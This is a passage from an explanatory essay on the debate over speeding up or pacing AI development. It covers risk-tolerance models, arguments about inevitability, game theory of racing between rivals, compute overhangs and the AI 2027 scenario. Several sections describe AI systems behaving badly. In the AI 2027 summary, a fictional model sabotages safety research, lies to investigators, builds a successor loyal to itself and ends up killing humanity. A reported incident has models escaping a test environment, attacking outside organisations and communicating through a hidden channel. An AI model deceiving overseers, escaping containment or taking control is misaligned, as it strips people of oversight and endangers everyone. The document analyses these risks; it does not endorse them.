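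He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says any lead is now only a few months, which is too short for many of his higher-risk cases. Rivals at about the same level would have to agree to stop together, perhaps with inspectors checking that their largest data centres were idle.

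A commenter objected that several items on the list describe only pauses that fail, which is no argument against one that works. That's true, but people deciding whether to push for a pause can't choose how well governments will carry it out. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Why longer lives matter more than wealth

Accelerationists also promise abundance, and abundance turns out to justify much less risk than longer life does. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year people use it, and that carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. People should go on using it until

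v = g/δ = 10% / 1% = 10

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 there and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. As people get richer, v rises, since they have more to live for and less use for more money.

How fast v rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people are. They would have to become 55 times richer before v reached 10, which would take 40 years and carry a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%, so people should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of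 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so they should never turn the AI on.

In a second model, people face the whole risk at once, when they adopt the AI. Jones then finds the highest risk worth taking:

| Benefit of the AI | γ ≈ 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption, immediately | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth a year and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

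The middle column is easy to check. When γ is 2, total welfare is proportional to 7/d − 1/(d + g), where d is the yearly death rate plus a net discount rate of 1%. The 7 represents the most well-being a person can have in a year, however rich. Without AI, the death rate is 1% and growth is 2%:

7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

With 10% growth, welfare rises to 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 ≈ 342, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or about 5%. If AI also halves the death rate, welfare is 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 ≈ 458, and the limit rises to 1 − 325/458, or about 29%.

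The reason is that Americans in this model already have six-sevenths of the well-being that money could give them, so even infinite wealth would add only the last seventh. Longer lives would give people more years of that well-being. Extinction would take years of life away, so the gain and the loss are of the same kind. An accelerationist who expects AI to make people rich but not long-lived therefore has a weak case for accepting much danger, unless γ is close to 1. Jones points out that poor people would accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

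Jones also finds that caring more about the future can make a larger risk acceptable. When he lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for an AI that brings unlimited consumption and halves the death rate rises from 30% to 91% (with γ = 2), because future generations live longer too. This result is compatible with *Astronomical Waste* because the two papers make different comparisons. Jones compares adopting the AI with never having its medicine, while Bostrom in 2003 compared getting the benefits now with getting them later. If a safer launch could bring the same medicine in 2050, people born after that date would lose nothing from the delay.

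Jones acknowledges that he left out the option of waiting while safety improves. Tom Houlden's 2024 follow-up, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which borrows Jones's title, adds safety progress to the model. In 2025 Houlden corrected an error in his code and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### If AI replaced humanity

The 2003 argument still seems to outweigh everything else for people who do care about future generations, but Matthew Barnett of Mechanize argues that it doesn't apply to AI. An asteroid that wiped out complex life might leave the galaxy empty for good, whereas an AI that killed everyone would still exist and could build a civilisation and settle the stars. Barnett concludes that the risk from AI should be measured by the threat to the 8 billion people alive today, without counting the trillions who might follow them.

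He then weighs those 8 billion lives against the lives that AI could save. He would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At today's death rate the number is closer to 620 million, which is still far more than 80 million, or 1% of 8 billion. Both judgments are consistent with the waiting condition above, which requires risk to fall by about half a point for each year of delay.

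The replacement argument depends on the strong premise that a future full of AIs would be about as good as a future full of people. If it were even 10% worse, the loss would be a tenth of an astronomical number, which would again far outweigh the interests of everyone alive. AIs might have no experiences at all, a possibility Bostrom has called "a Disneyland without children". Barnett answers that nobody has shown why minds need to be biological to matter. His answer supports the view that AIs could have valuable lives, but it gives no reason to think that the particular AIs that killed everyone would have them.

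Barnett has a second argument that doesn't rely on this premise. He says people can't predict what a delay would do over millions of years, just as they can't predict the effects of a housing policy over a few decades. He thinks they should judge a delay by its nearer effects unless it would change the far future permanently and in a known direction. This is the better argument, though extinction is an unusual case because its long-term effect is clear. If humans die out this century, there will be none in a million years.

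### Consent, children and the promised medicine

Olle Häggström objects less to Bostrom's arithmetic than to his silence on consent, which he calls "shockingly elitist". He writes in *Full speed ahead* that if someone asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most wouldn't even say 1% and would think the question was crazy. He thinks a launch should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Häggström gives his age as 58, older than most people, so his narrow self-interest should incline him toward speed.

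Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way to evade criticism, since he can publish a case for haste and then, when critics attack it, say that he was only exploring one moral view. In the discussion under the paper, Bostrom said almost exactly that. He would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but he thinks it may be one part of a sound view, like a faction in a parliament, and so worth studying separately. Philosophers often work this way. But Bostrom concludes the paper by saying, without qualification, that surgery is the right comparison for superintelligence, and a hurried reader could easily take that as his overall judgement.

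He answered the objection about consent by saying that people can study the effects of a choice without settling who should make it. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but still wants to know the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery comparison has a weakness, because a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, while a patient risks only his own.

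Other commenters thought the model ignored what parents care about. Jan Kulveit wrote that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that counting healthy years misses both wishes. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting while concern for ageing parents favours haste, so the two roughly cancel out. That might be true for family members who are already alive, but no similar concern offsets the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom agreed that this wish would need a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write.

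The commenters disagreed about how strong that wish is. One cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked a simple question about human extinction did not rate it as uniquely bad. The researchers also found that more people rated it as uniquely bad when asked to think about the long-term consequences. People's answers seem to depend on whether they have been prompted to think about the future, so it is hard to say what they would consent to.

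Critics raised two objections to the promised medicine. The first, which Bostrom did not answer, was that everyone in the model receives it. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received it and lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and hardly any risk would be worth taking for that.

The second was that medicine might improve without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that this would justify a longer wait. In one of his paper's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, and it might then make sense to put off AGI for 50 years. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He told commenters that longevity research has been slow, and that few people sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. He suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed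 up longevity research, which he saw as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

A further objection was that some outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The model does not include these outcomes. Including them would increase the estimated harm of a bad launch, and would favour waiting if safety research made them less likely.

### What the answer depends on

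Much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of the risk. With a death rate of 0.7% a year, the simplified condition implies that waiting is worthwhile only if research removes about 13% of the remaining risk each year when that risk is 5%, 2.8% when it is 20%, and 0.7% when it is 50%. People who think that AI is very dangerous therefore need much less faith in safety research to favour a delay than people who think it is fairly safe.

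The argument also depends on how fast the risk would fall during a delay. Bostrom's tables cover rates from no progress to 99% a year, and no experiment has narrowed that range. Barnett expects a delay to achieve very little, so he would oppose most delays even if he thought the danger was greater. Some accelerationists go further and say that nobody can stop AI, in which case there is no delay to evaluate.

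The last is whose interests count. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would expect to live 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the best delay for them would grow from eight months to 11 years.

The simplified condition can include future generations too. Suppose that extinction would cost them w times as much as it would cost people alive today, and that a short delay would cost them nothing. Waiting then pays if

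−p′ > m × (1 − p) / (1 + w)

On a strict person-affecting view, w is 0, and if the risk is 20%, it must fall by 0.56 percentage points a year to justify delay. If future generations matter as much in total as the present one, w is 1 and the required fall is 0.28 points a year. In *Astronomical Waste*, w is so large that almost any reduction in risk is worth a year's delay. If Barnett's replacement argument succeeds, w is again about 0.

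## The case from inevitability, rivalry and safety through speed

Weighing the costs of a delay makes sense only if somebody can cause one. Some accelerationists say nobody can, because AI is too useful to leave unbuilt. Others accept that the United States could slow down, but expect China to take the lead if it did. Still others think going fast is safer. People can hold any of these views without thinking that speed is good in itself.

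### Whether anyone can stop full automation

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They expect society to automate all work because machines that replace workers are more useful than tools that help them. A vacuum cleaner needs someone to push it, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms unattended. They conclude that people can only hasten full automation or wait for others to start it.

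Much of their evidence concerns inventions that several people made at about the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The legal scholar Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites surveys of hundreds of important technologies, which found that two or more teams had invented almost all of them independently at nearly the same time.

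Lists of coincidences don't show how common coincidences are. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that try to count them. In structural biology, separate teams worked out the same structure for about 2.9% of proteins. Only about 0.02% of successful US patent applications led to a dispute over who had invented something first. Suppose that someone abandons an idea, and that each year there is a 2.5% chance of someone else publishing it. The chance that nobody does so within 20 years is

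0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60

The figure is much lower for ideas that people expect to be important, because more people look for them. The most popular group of proteins in one dataset attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of someone finding an idea is 10%, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years drops to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Many companies already know that AGI would be important, so this evidence supports one of Barnett and colleagues' claims, that a single company's refusal to build AGI wouldn't prevent it for long. It doesn't show that governments couldn't prevent AGI, because the rival inventors in these studies were free to work on their inventions.

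It also allows for long delays. Even if an abandoned idea had a 10% chance each year of being found by someone else, half of such ideas would remain undiscovered for more than six years. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes the writer Brian Potter on the maser, the forerunner of the laser, whose ingredients existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them.

### Technologies that people delayed or gave up

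Barnett and colleagues expect restraint to fail when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas also heat homes, but nuclear weapons had no substitute. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread online. They consider human cloning a poor test of this view, because any competitive advantage from it would take decades to appear.

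Matthijs Maas warns in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that history written this way leaves out the technologies nobody built. He has compiled about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need more study. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. Governments also dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

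Some of these cases tell us little about AI. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and several countries that gave up on the bomb had a nuclear-armed ally. Maas himself says that AI lacks some of the features that made restraint easier, such as a project having nothing to sell until the end and being controlled by a single institution. AI companies sell each new model, and several of them are competing.

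Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* attacks the determinist theory behind the essay. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. A determinist could answer that Mexico did eventually adopt wheeled transport, but Drago replies that a theory which allows for any length of delay can never be wrong. He makes a similar complaint about "decisive advantage": if people judge the advantage only after seeing whether a technology spread, no example can count against the rule. This is a fair criticism of the general theory, but it matters less for AI, because Barnett and colleagues name the advantage beforehand. They expect countries that adopt advanced AI to grow much faster than countries that don't.

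Drago's best counterexample is renewable energy. Fossil fuels once had no competitive substitute, so governments subsidised one until it became cheap. He wants investors to do the same for AI that assists workers, and thinks they must act while ordinary workers still have money to spend. But a solar panel produces the same electricity as a coal plant without needing a miner, whereas an AI assistant still needs a worker, so it would have to remain better value than a machine that works alone. Drago also has a commercial interest in AI that assists people, as his company, Workshop Labs, is building AI models that each serve one person.

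The two sides disagree less than their essays suggest. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use. They deny only that people can forgo it entirely. Most supporters of pacing ask only for a delay. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

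*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that technology does much to shape society but argues that the route still matters. It gives the example of the British Empire, which it says was bound to end. Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. A slower route to full automation would likewise give society more time to prepare. The essay admits that delay also does harm, and predicts that people will die because of campaigns against self-driving cars.

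The Mechanize essay uses a forecast as a premise for a recommendation. But if a startup can bring full automation forward by a year, a regulator can presumably delay it by as much. The case for hurrying therefore depends on full automation being good, which the essay discusses in only a few sentences, mostly about medical cures and better experiences. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years, and two in three within 100. Mechanize has argued that people could live on investments and redistribution instead. That may be right, but anyone deciding whether to help would want to know those estimates first.

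The authors also sell what they predict. Drago points out that Mechanize needs scarce engineers, who may be more willing to join if they believe refusing would change nothing. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen's related warning that influential people's belief in technological determinism has consequences even if technology doesn't drive history.

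### Racing a rival

A government that could slow AI development may still fear that its rivals would not slow theirs. Aschenbrenner made this argument about China in 2024, and the Trump administration has argued similarly. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI, and the White House's AI Action Plan that July treated AI as a race that America had to win. Some American politicians now want to slow development instead. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause it.

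Whether a country should race depends partly on how dangerous racing is. Suppose two countries can each race or slow down. If they avoid a catastrophe, a country gets 100 points for leading, 60 for staying level and 30 for trailing. If there is a catastrophe, both get nothing. For simplicity, assume there is no risk of catastrophe if both slow down.

The table multiplies each prize by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and shows the result for one of the two countries.

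| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Both slow | It races alone | It slows alone | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 60 | 95 | 28.5 | 54 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 50% | 60% | 60 | 50 | 15 | 24 | Do what the rival does |
| 50% | 80% | 60 | 50 | 15 | 12 | Slow, whatever the rival does |

When the risks are 5% and 10%, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 54 points, though they would get 60 if both slowed. They need an enforceable agreement, because each would gain by breaking it.

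At 50% and 60%, neither country wants to race if the other slows down. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. The main obstacle to both countries slowing down is mistrust. At 50% and 80%, racing is so dangerous that a country should slow down even if its rival doesn't.

With these prizes, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the risk passes 40%, since 100 × 0.6 = 60. Joining a rival who is already racing is not worthwhile if doing so would cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than half. Someone who thinks AI poses no danger would see no dilemma, because slowing down would only postpone the benefits.

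People who are very afraid of China might score falling behind at zero points, the same as a catastrophe. On that scoring, a country should never slow down alone while its rival races. But if racing alone carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, people with this fear should still prefer slowing together (60 points) to racing alone (50). Their fear is a good reason not to slow down alone, but a much weaker reason to reject a treaty.

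It does mean they need more trust. At risks of 50% and 60%, a country should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 47% likely to do the same. If trailing is worth nothing, that threshold rises to 71%. Inspections of data centres could provide some of that trust.

Companies face a similar choice. The economist Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that American labs feel locked in a prisoner's dilemma with one another and, to a lesser extent, with China. But the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the danger is now great enough that a lab should stop even if the others continue, and that doing so would make it easier for the others to stop too. He says this conclusion depends on the level of danger. Mowshowitz was not yet persuaded, but said he had become much less sure.

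Hammond, who supports pacing, writes in *We Should Slow Down* (2026) that market competition and the need to pay off debts are driving the race between the two leading companies. American law can restrain both, which makes this race easier to slow than the one with China. Hammond suggests an industry agreement with a narrow antitrust exemption, and would address China only after American companies have solved their own problem.

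Anthropic has already slowed down a little on its own. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It wants the law to require frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that Anthropic would accept a much longer wait if its rivals had to wait too.

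A leading country could also use its lead to gain time. In *Should we pace AI self improvement*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommend extending the American lead while keeping open the possibility of international cooperation. A reader objected that extending the lead seems to require more of the research they may want to slow. The United States could partly avoid this problem by restricting its rivals' access to chips or protecting its models from theft, but such measures might make those rivals less willing to cooperate.

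A lead also lasts less time as research speeds up. A rival that would need six months at its current pace to catch up with a paused leader would need only three if AI doubled that pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from a METR investigation that progress at Anthropic is already at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research.

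### Learning from weaker systems

Some people would want fast progress even without a rival. Katja Grace lists several of their reasons in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, including that speed now might make later progress smoother or slower, and that safety research may work best just before developers build a dangerous system. Bostrom relies on a version of the second idea when he recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing.

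The argument works best for products that fail in small ways. The makers of a self-driving car can't find all its faults until it drives in real traffic, and they can learn from a low-speed collision how to prevent a worse one. Developers who kept their systems in the laboratory until they seemed perfect would learn such lessons later, from more powerful systems that more people depended on.

But this kind of learning takes time. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how developers have to wait for real-world data, and how people may be reluctant to be test subjects. Suppose that researchers need two months to find a serious fault in a model. If a company releases a model every six months, it can fix the fault before the next release. If it releases one every week, about eight more will be out by the time anyone finds the fault. Hammond says that the slowness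 of human researchers used to create long gaps between releases automatically, and that automated research will shrink them.

Fist and Khan describe how, in July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. An accelerationist could say that this is how learning ought to work, because the fault appeared while the models were weak enough to contain. But Mowshowitz adds that the models had shared what amounted to a message board during months of training, and that OpenAI discovered it only after the attack on Hugging Face.

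The company responded partly by slowing development, so it needed time to use even this lesson. Lessons from weak models may also not carry over to strong ones, because researchers get little practice at detecting hidden mistakes when they study models that can't hide them.

### What builds up during a pause

In this debate, an overhang is a gap between what developers have built and what they could quickly build with the chips and methods they already have. Suppose companies normally quadruple the computing power they use for their largest models each year. If they stop training for two years while chip production continues as before, their next model could use 4 × 4 = 16 times as much power as the last. A pause could therefore lead to a jump that nobody is ready for, whereas two smaller steps would have been manageable because people would have had a year to find the faults in an intermediate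 model.

This is a real drawback but easy to exaggerate. The sixteenfold model would arrive no earlier than it would have without the pause, and safety researchers would have had two years to prepare for it. Companies would also probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models on them. If the available computing power only doubled each year, the jump after two years would be fourfold, the same as in an ordinary year.

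Regulators could also lift the limit gradually. Cheating is the harder problem, because a company that secretly broke the pause after two years could move far ahead of the companies that obeyed it. The temptation to cheat would grow as chips accumulated.

Some accelerationists want to use up the available chips now, to leave less room for a sudden jump in AI capabilities later. This might work if the supply of chips didn't respond to demand. But as Drago observes, the current investment boom followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Much of that money has gone into building more computing capacity, so moving early has also helped make later jumps possible.

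In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) writes that halting AI development and resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. He finds pacing more promising because it would adjust the speed of development to how well society is coping. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve in practice.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Romeo Dean propose auditing how AI companies use their computing power and moving some of it away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, that research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Developers would keep learning from real use. The overhang would remain, though, because the company could move the chips back to research once the rule ended.

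Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

Fast progress creates overhangs too. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Ben Thompson (2026) rejects the philosophy behind pacing and trusts people to work things out along the way, but he says rapid improvement has opened several gaps. One is a "capability overhang", which generally means the difference between what models can do and what anyone has learned to do with them. Slower improvement would narrow these gaps and, he notes, also suit the labs' business.

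Accelerationists might therefore have their own reasons to support pacing. Fist and Khan argue that temporarily limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could move the same people and chips to safety work or to spreading AI through the economy. They also worry that a frightened public would otherwise demand something cruder, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres, which would hold back medical and commercial uses along with the dangerous research. Venkatesh Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", makes its own version of the argument.

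## What the authors of AI 2027 say they were doing

Much of the argument over whether AGI forecasts amount to advocacy focuses on *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public prediction platform. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, which advises American policymakers, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. Scott Alexander, the fifth author, writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

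### One story with two endings

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company used to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research. By early 2026 its models make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and each extra programmer helps less than the last. By September a successor, Agent-4, makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

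In AI 2027, China's government merges its best AI researchers into a group led by a company called DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model and let anyone who has them run it. By late summer DeepCent is only two months behind, so Americans who want to slow down have to explain why China wouldn't take the lead.

Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and the developers could check its honesty only on a narrow range of questions. The first clue is that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research after random noise disrupts its workings. Noise should make it worse, so it seems to have been sabotaging the work. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company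 and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and the successor wins officials' trust while the United States and China build up their armies. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange a peace treaty under which both countries hand control to a single AI that the two systems designed together. In mid-2030, that AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

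In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running but stops its copies from sharing a memory. Researchers then question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the system down. OpenBrain goes back to weaker models that reason in readable English, and works up from them to a superintelligence that does what its makers want. People survive and poverty disappears, but a tiny group controls the AI. In China, the AIs help organise a bloodless coup.

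If two of the ten committee members changed their minds, one ending would become the other. AI 2027 therefore presents the catastrophe as still preventable in late 2027, though only just.

### How they wrote it

Kokotajlo described the work to the writer Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, published on jasmi.news. He and Lifland started the project, and the others joined over the following months. One of them was Jonas Vollmer, whose venture capital firm had invested early in Anthropic. Kokotajlo estimates that the project took five people more than half a year of full-time work.

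The AI 2027 team wrote about one period, asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then added the slowdown ending to show how things might go better.

The team also ran about 25 tabletop war games and used them for ideas when writing the strangest parts of 2027. In one game, the players had their superhuman AIs invent a reliable lie detector for humans. Leaders could then prove every day that they were keeping a treaty, which made treaties much easier to agree on. But the president also tested his own staff and found that many were disloyal, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says nobody on the team had thought of this before.

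More than 100 people commented on the December 2024 draft, including congressional staff and researchers at Washington think tanks. That many readers can catch a lot of mistakes, but they are less likely to challenge an assumption that most of them share. Kokotajlo says the team asked people in Washington what they expected to happen politically, found that nobody knew, and went with its best guess. He recalls that an early draft had SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, becoming law. The bill failed, so the published story contains almost no meaningful regulation.

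Five research papers accompany the story. They cover the growth of computing power, when AI might match the best programmers, the speed of progress after that, the goals AI systems might develop, and the security of AI companies against theft. Alexander then rewrote the story several times to make it more readable, and the site credits him with "the fun parts".

### What they claim for it

The authors call the scenario their best guess. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that most fiction is dangerous to learn from, because its writers want to entertain people or prove a point rather than represent reality correctly. He hopes people will draw lessons from *AI 2027*, but says he did not write it with a particular lesson in mind. He calls the story one branch of a tree of possible futures, and says the probability of events going exactly as it describes is "extremely small".

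For 2025 and 2026, the period its authors are most confident about, AI 2027 mainly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 of the scenario, AI starts to speed up its own development, which makes those trends much less reliable. The authors think progress that year could be up to five times faster or slower than they describe. In the scenario, AI takes about twelve months to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything, but they say it could plausibly take ten weeks or five years. They compare forecasting what happens by October 2027 to guessing the moves of a far better chess player.

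They also expected most of this to happen later than the title suggests. Lifland told AXRP that the story's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten. The rest of the team, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Lifland's median was 2030 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story, OpenBrain has one in March 2027, about three years earlier than Lifland's median and before the intelligence explosion is fully under way.

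Alexander said they kept the earlier date because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year and because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning there is about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. That is a much weaker claim than many people would take from the title. The authors didn't hide this. Alexander explained it on launch day, and the timelines paper gave the later medians. But the main text of the site's introduction didn't explain it until November 2025.

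The authors write that they "emphatically are not" mixing prediction with recommendation. An appendix to the print edition of *AI 2027* adds that even the slowdown ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions and isn't a plan they think people should aim for. The preface says they have no desire to hype AI.

But they did want to influence readers. They say on the site that slowing down is better than racing, and that they hope to start a conversation about how to steer toward a good future. Alexander helped with publicity and hoped the scenario would either make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible" or get people to say specifically why they disagreed.

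None of this contradicts their claim that they aimed for accuracy. A doctor who tells a smoker the risk of lung cancer probably hopes the smoker will quit, and the figure can still be right. A similar hope would be a problem for AI 2027 if it had changed the forecast. The best evidence that something like this happened is the title, because the team kept the more dramatic date after its own median forecasts had moved past 2027. But changing the date of every event in a finished story would have been a lot of work, and Kokotajlo had also started with 2027.

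### Why put dates on a story

Kokotajlo thinks that writing a dated story teaches the writer something, because going year by year means asking how each change would affect the next. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he realised that companies that fall behind in a race will have a reason to start demanding safety rules. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals demand such rules in July 2027, too late to slow OpenBrain down.

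A writer who gives dates also risks embarrassment. Kokotajlo says that many people avoid writing scenarios because nobody can criticise them later for predictions they never wrote down. He expects 2027 to be "a mess", with critics pointing out everything his team got wrong. Someone who only wanted to sell a product or a policy would probably have chosen a vaguer title. But a fair test of the forecasts has to include the probabilities that each author gave, as well as the dates in the story. If the first superhuman coder appears in 2030, the scenario will have been three years early, but Lifland's median will have been exactly right.

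Two people who have each written a dated scenario can also find where they disagree. They might expect the same things for three years, after which one predicts an intelligence explosion and the other a gradual change in the economy. They can then wait and see who was right. Kokotajlo invites critics to accept *AI 2027* up to the point where they think it goes wrong and write their own continuation from there.

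Few people have published detailed alternatives to *AI 2027*. The team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios and received about 15 entries, most of which Kokotajlo considered poor. He would especially like to hear from optimists at AI companies. He complains that Sam Altman, in his hopeful essay about the coming years, says little about how to make AI safe or who will control it, and that Amodei gives no dates in *Machines of Loving Grace* and simply assumes that AI will have the right goals. With so few alternatives, readers may give *AI 2027* more weight than its authors say one scenario deserves.

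### The forecast from 2021

The authors' main evidence that such stories can be accurate is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It grew out of a workshop at the think tank AI Impacts, and he guesses that it took him two months at half-time. According to *AI 2027*, it correctly predicted:

- chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers;
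- inference scaling, which means using more computing power on each answer;
- sweeping controls on exports of AI chips;
- training runs that cost $100 million.

Kokotajlo also guessed that companies would train chatbots to give dull official answers about their own feelings, and that users would then demand more personality.

Astral Codex Ten lists some of Kokotajlo's mistaken predictions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI-generated propaganda, which had not appeared by the time *AI 2027* came out. In two of these three cases, he expected events later than they happened, which is some evidence that he doesn't habitually predict things too early.

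Both lists come from *AI 2027*'s own authors, and people tend to remember old forecasts that came true and forget the rest. Kokotajlo's partial answer is that hardly anyone else was writing scenarios, so his wasn't one lucky success among many. He also told jasmi.news that dozens of people could have done as well, and that he was mostly writing down what specialists already believed.

A larger problem is that the 2021 post stopped at 2026. Kokotajlo had promised a sequel about later years, but OpenAI hired him and limited what he could say in public. His success therefore gives people much more reason to trust him on chips and chatbots than on what happens once AI takes over AI research.

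### The recommendations that followed

In 2025 Kokotajlo said that his team was working on two more branches and a "policy playbook", which would set out what people should do. Several smaller pieces came first. The AI Futures Project published Nick Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* in December 2025, and a month later Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*

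AI Futures Project published the full recommendations in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists *AI 2040*'s authors as Larsen, Dean, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Alexander wrote some of the text but chose not to be a co-author, partly so he could discuss it more freely.

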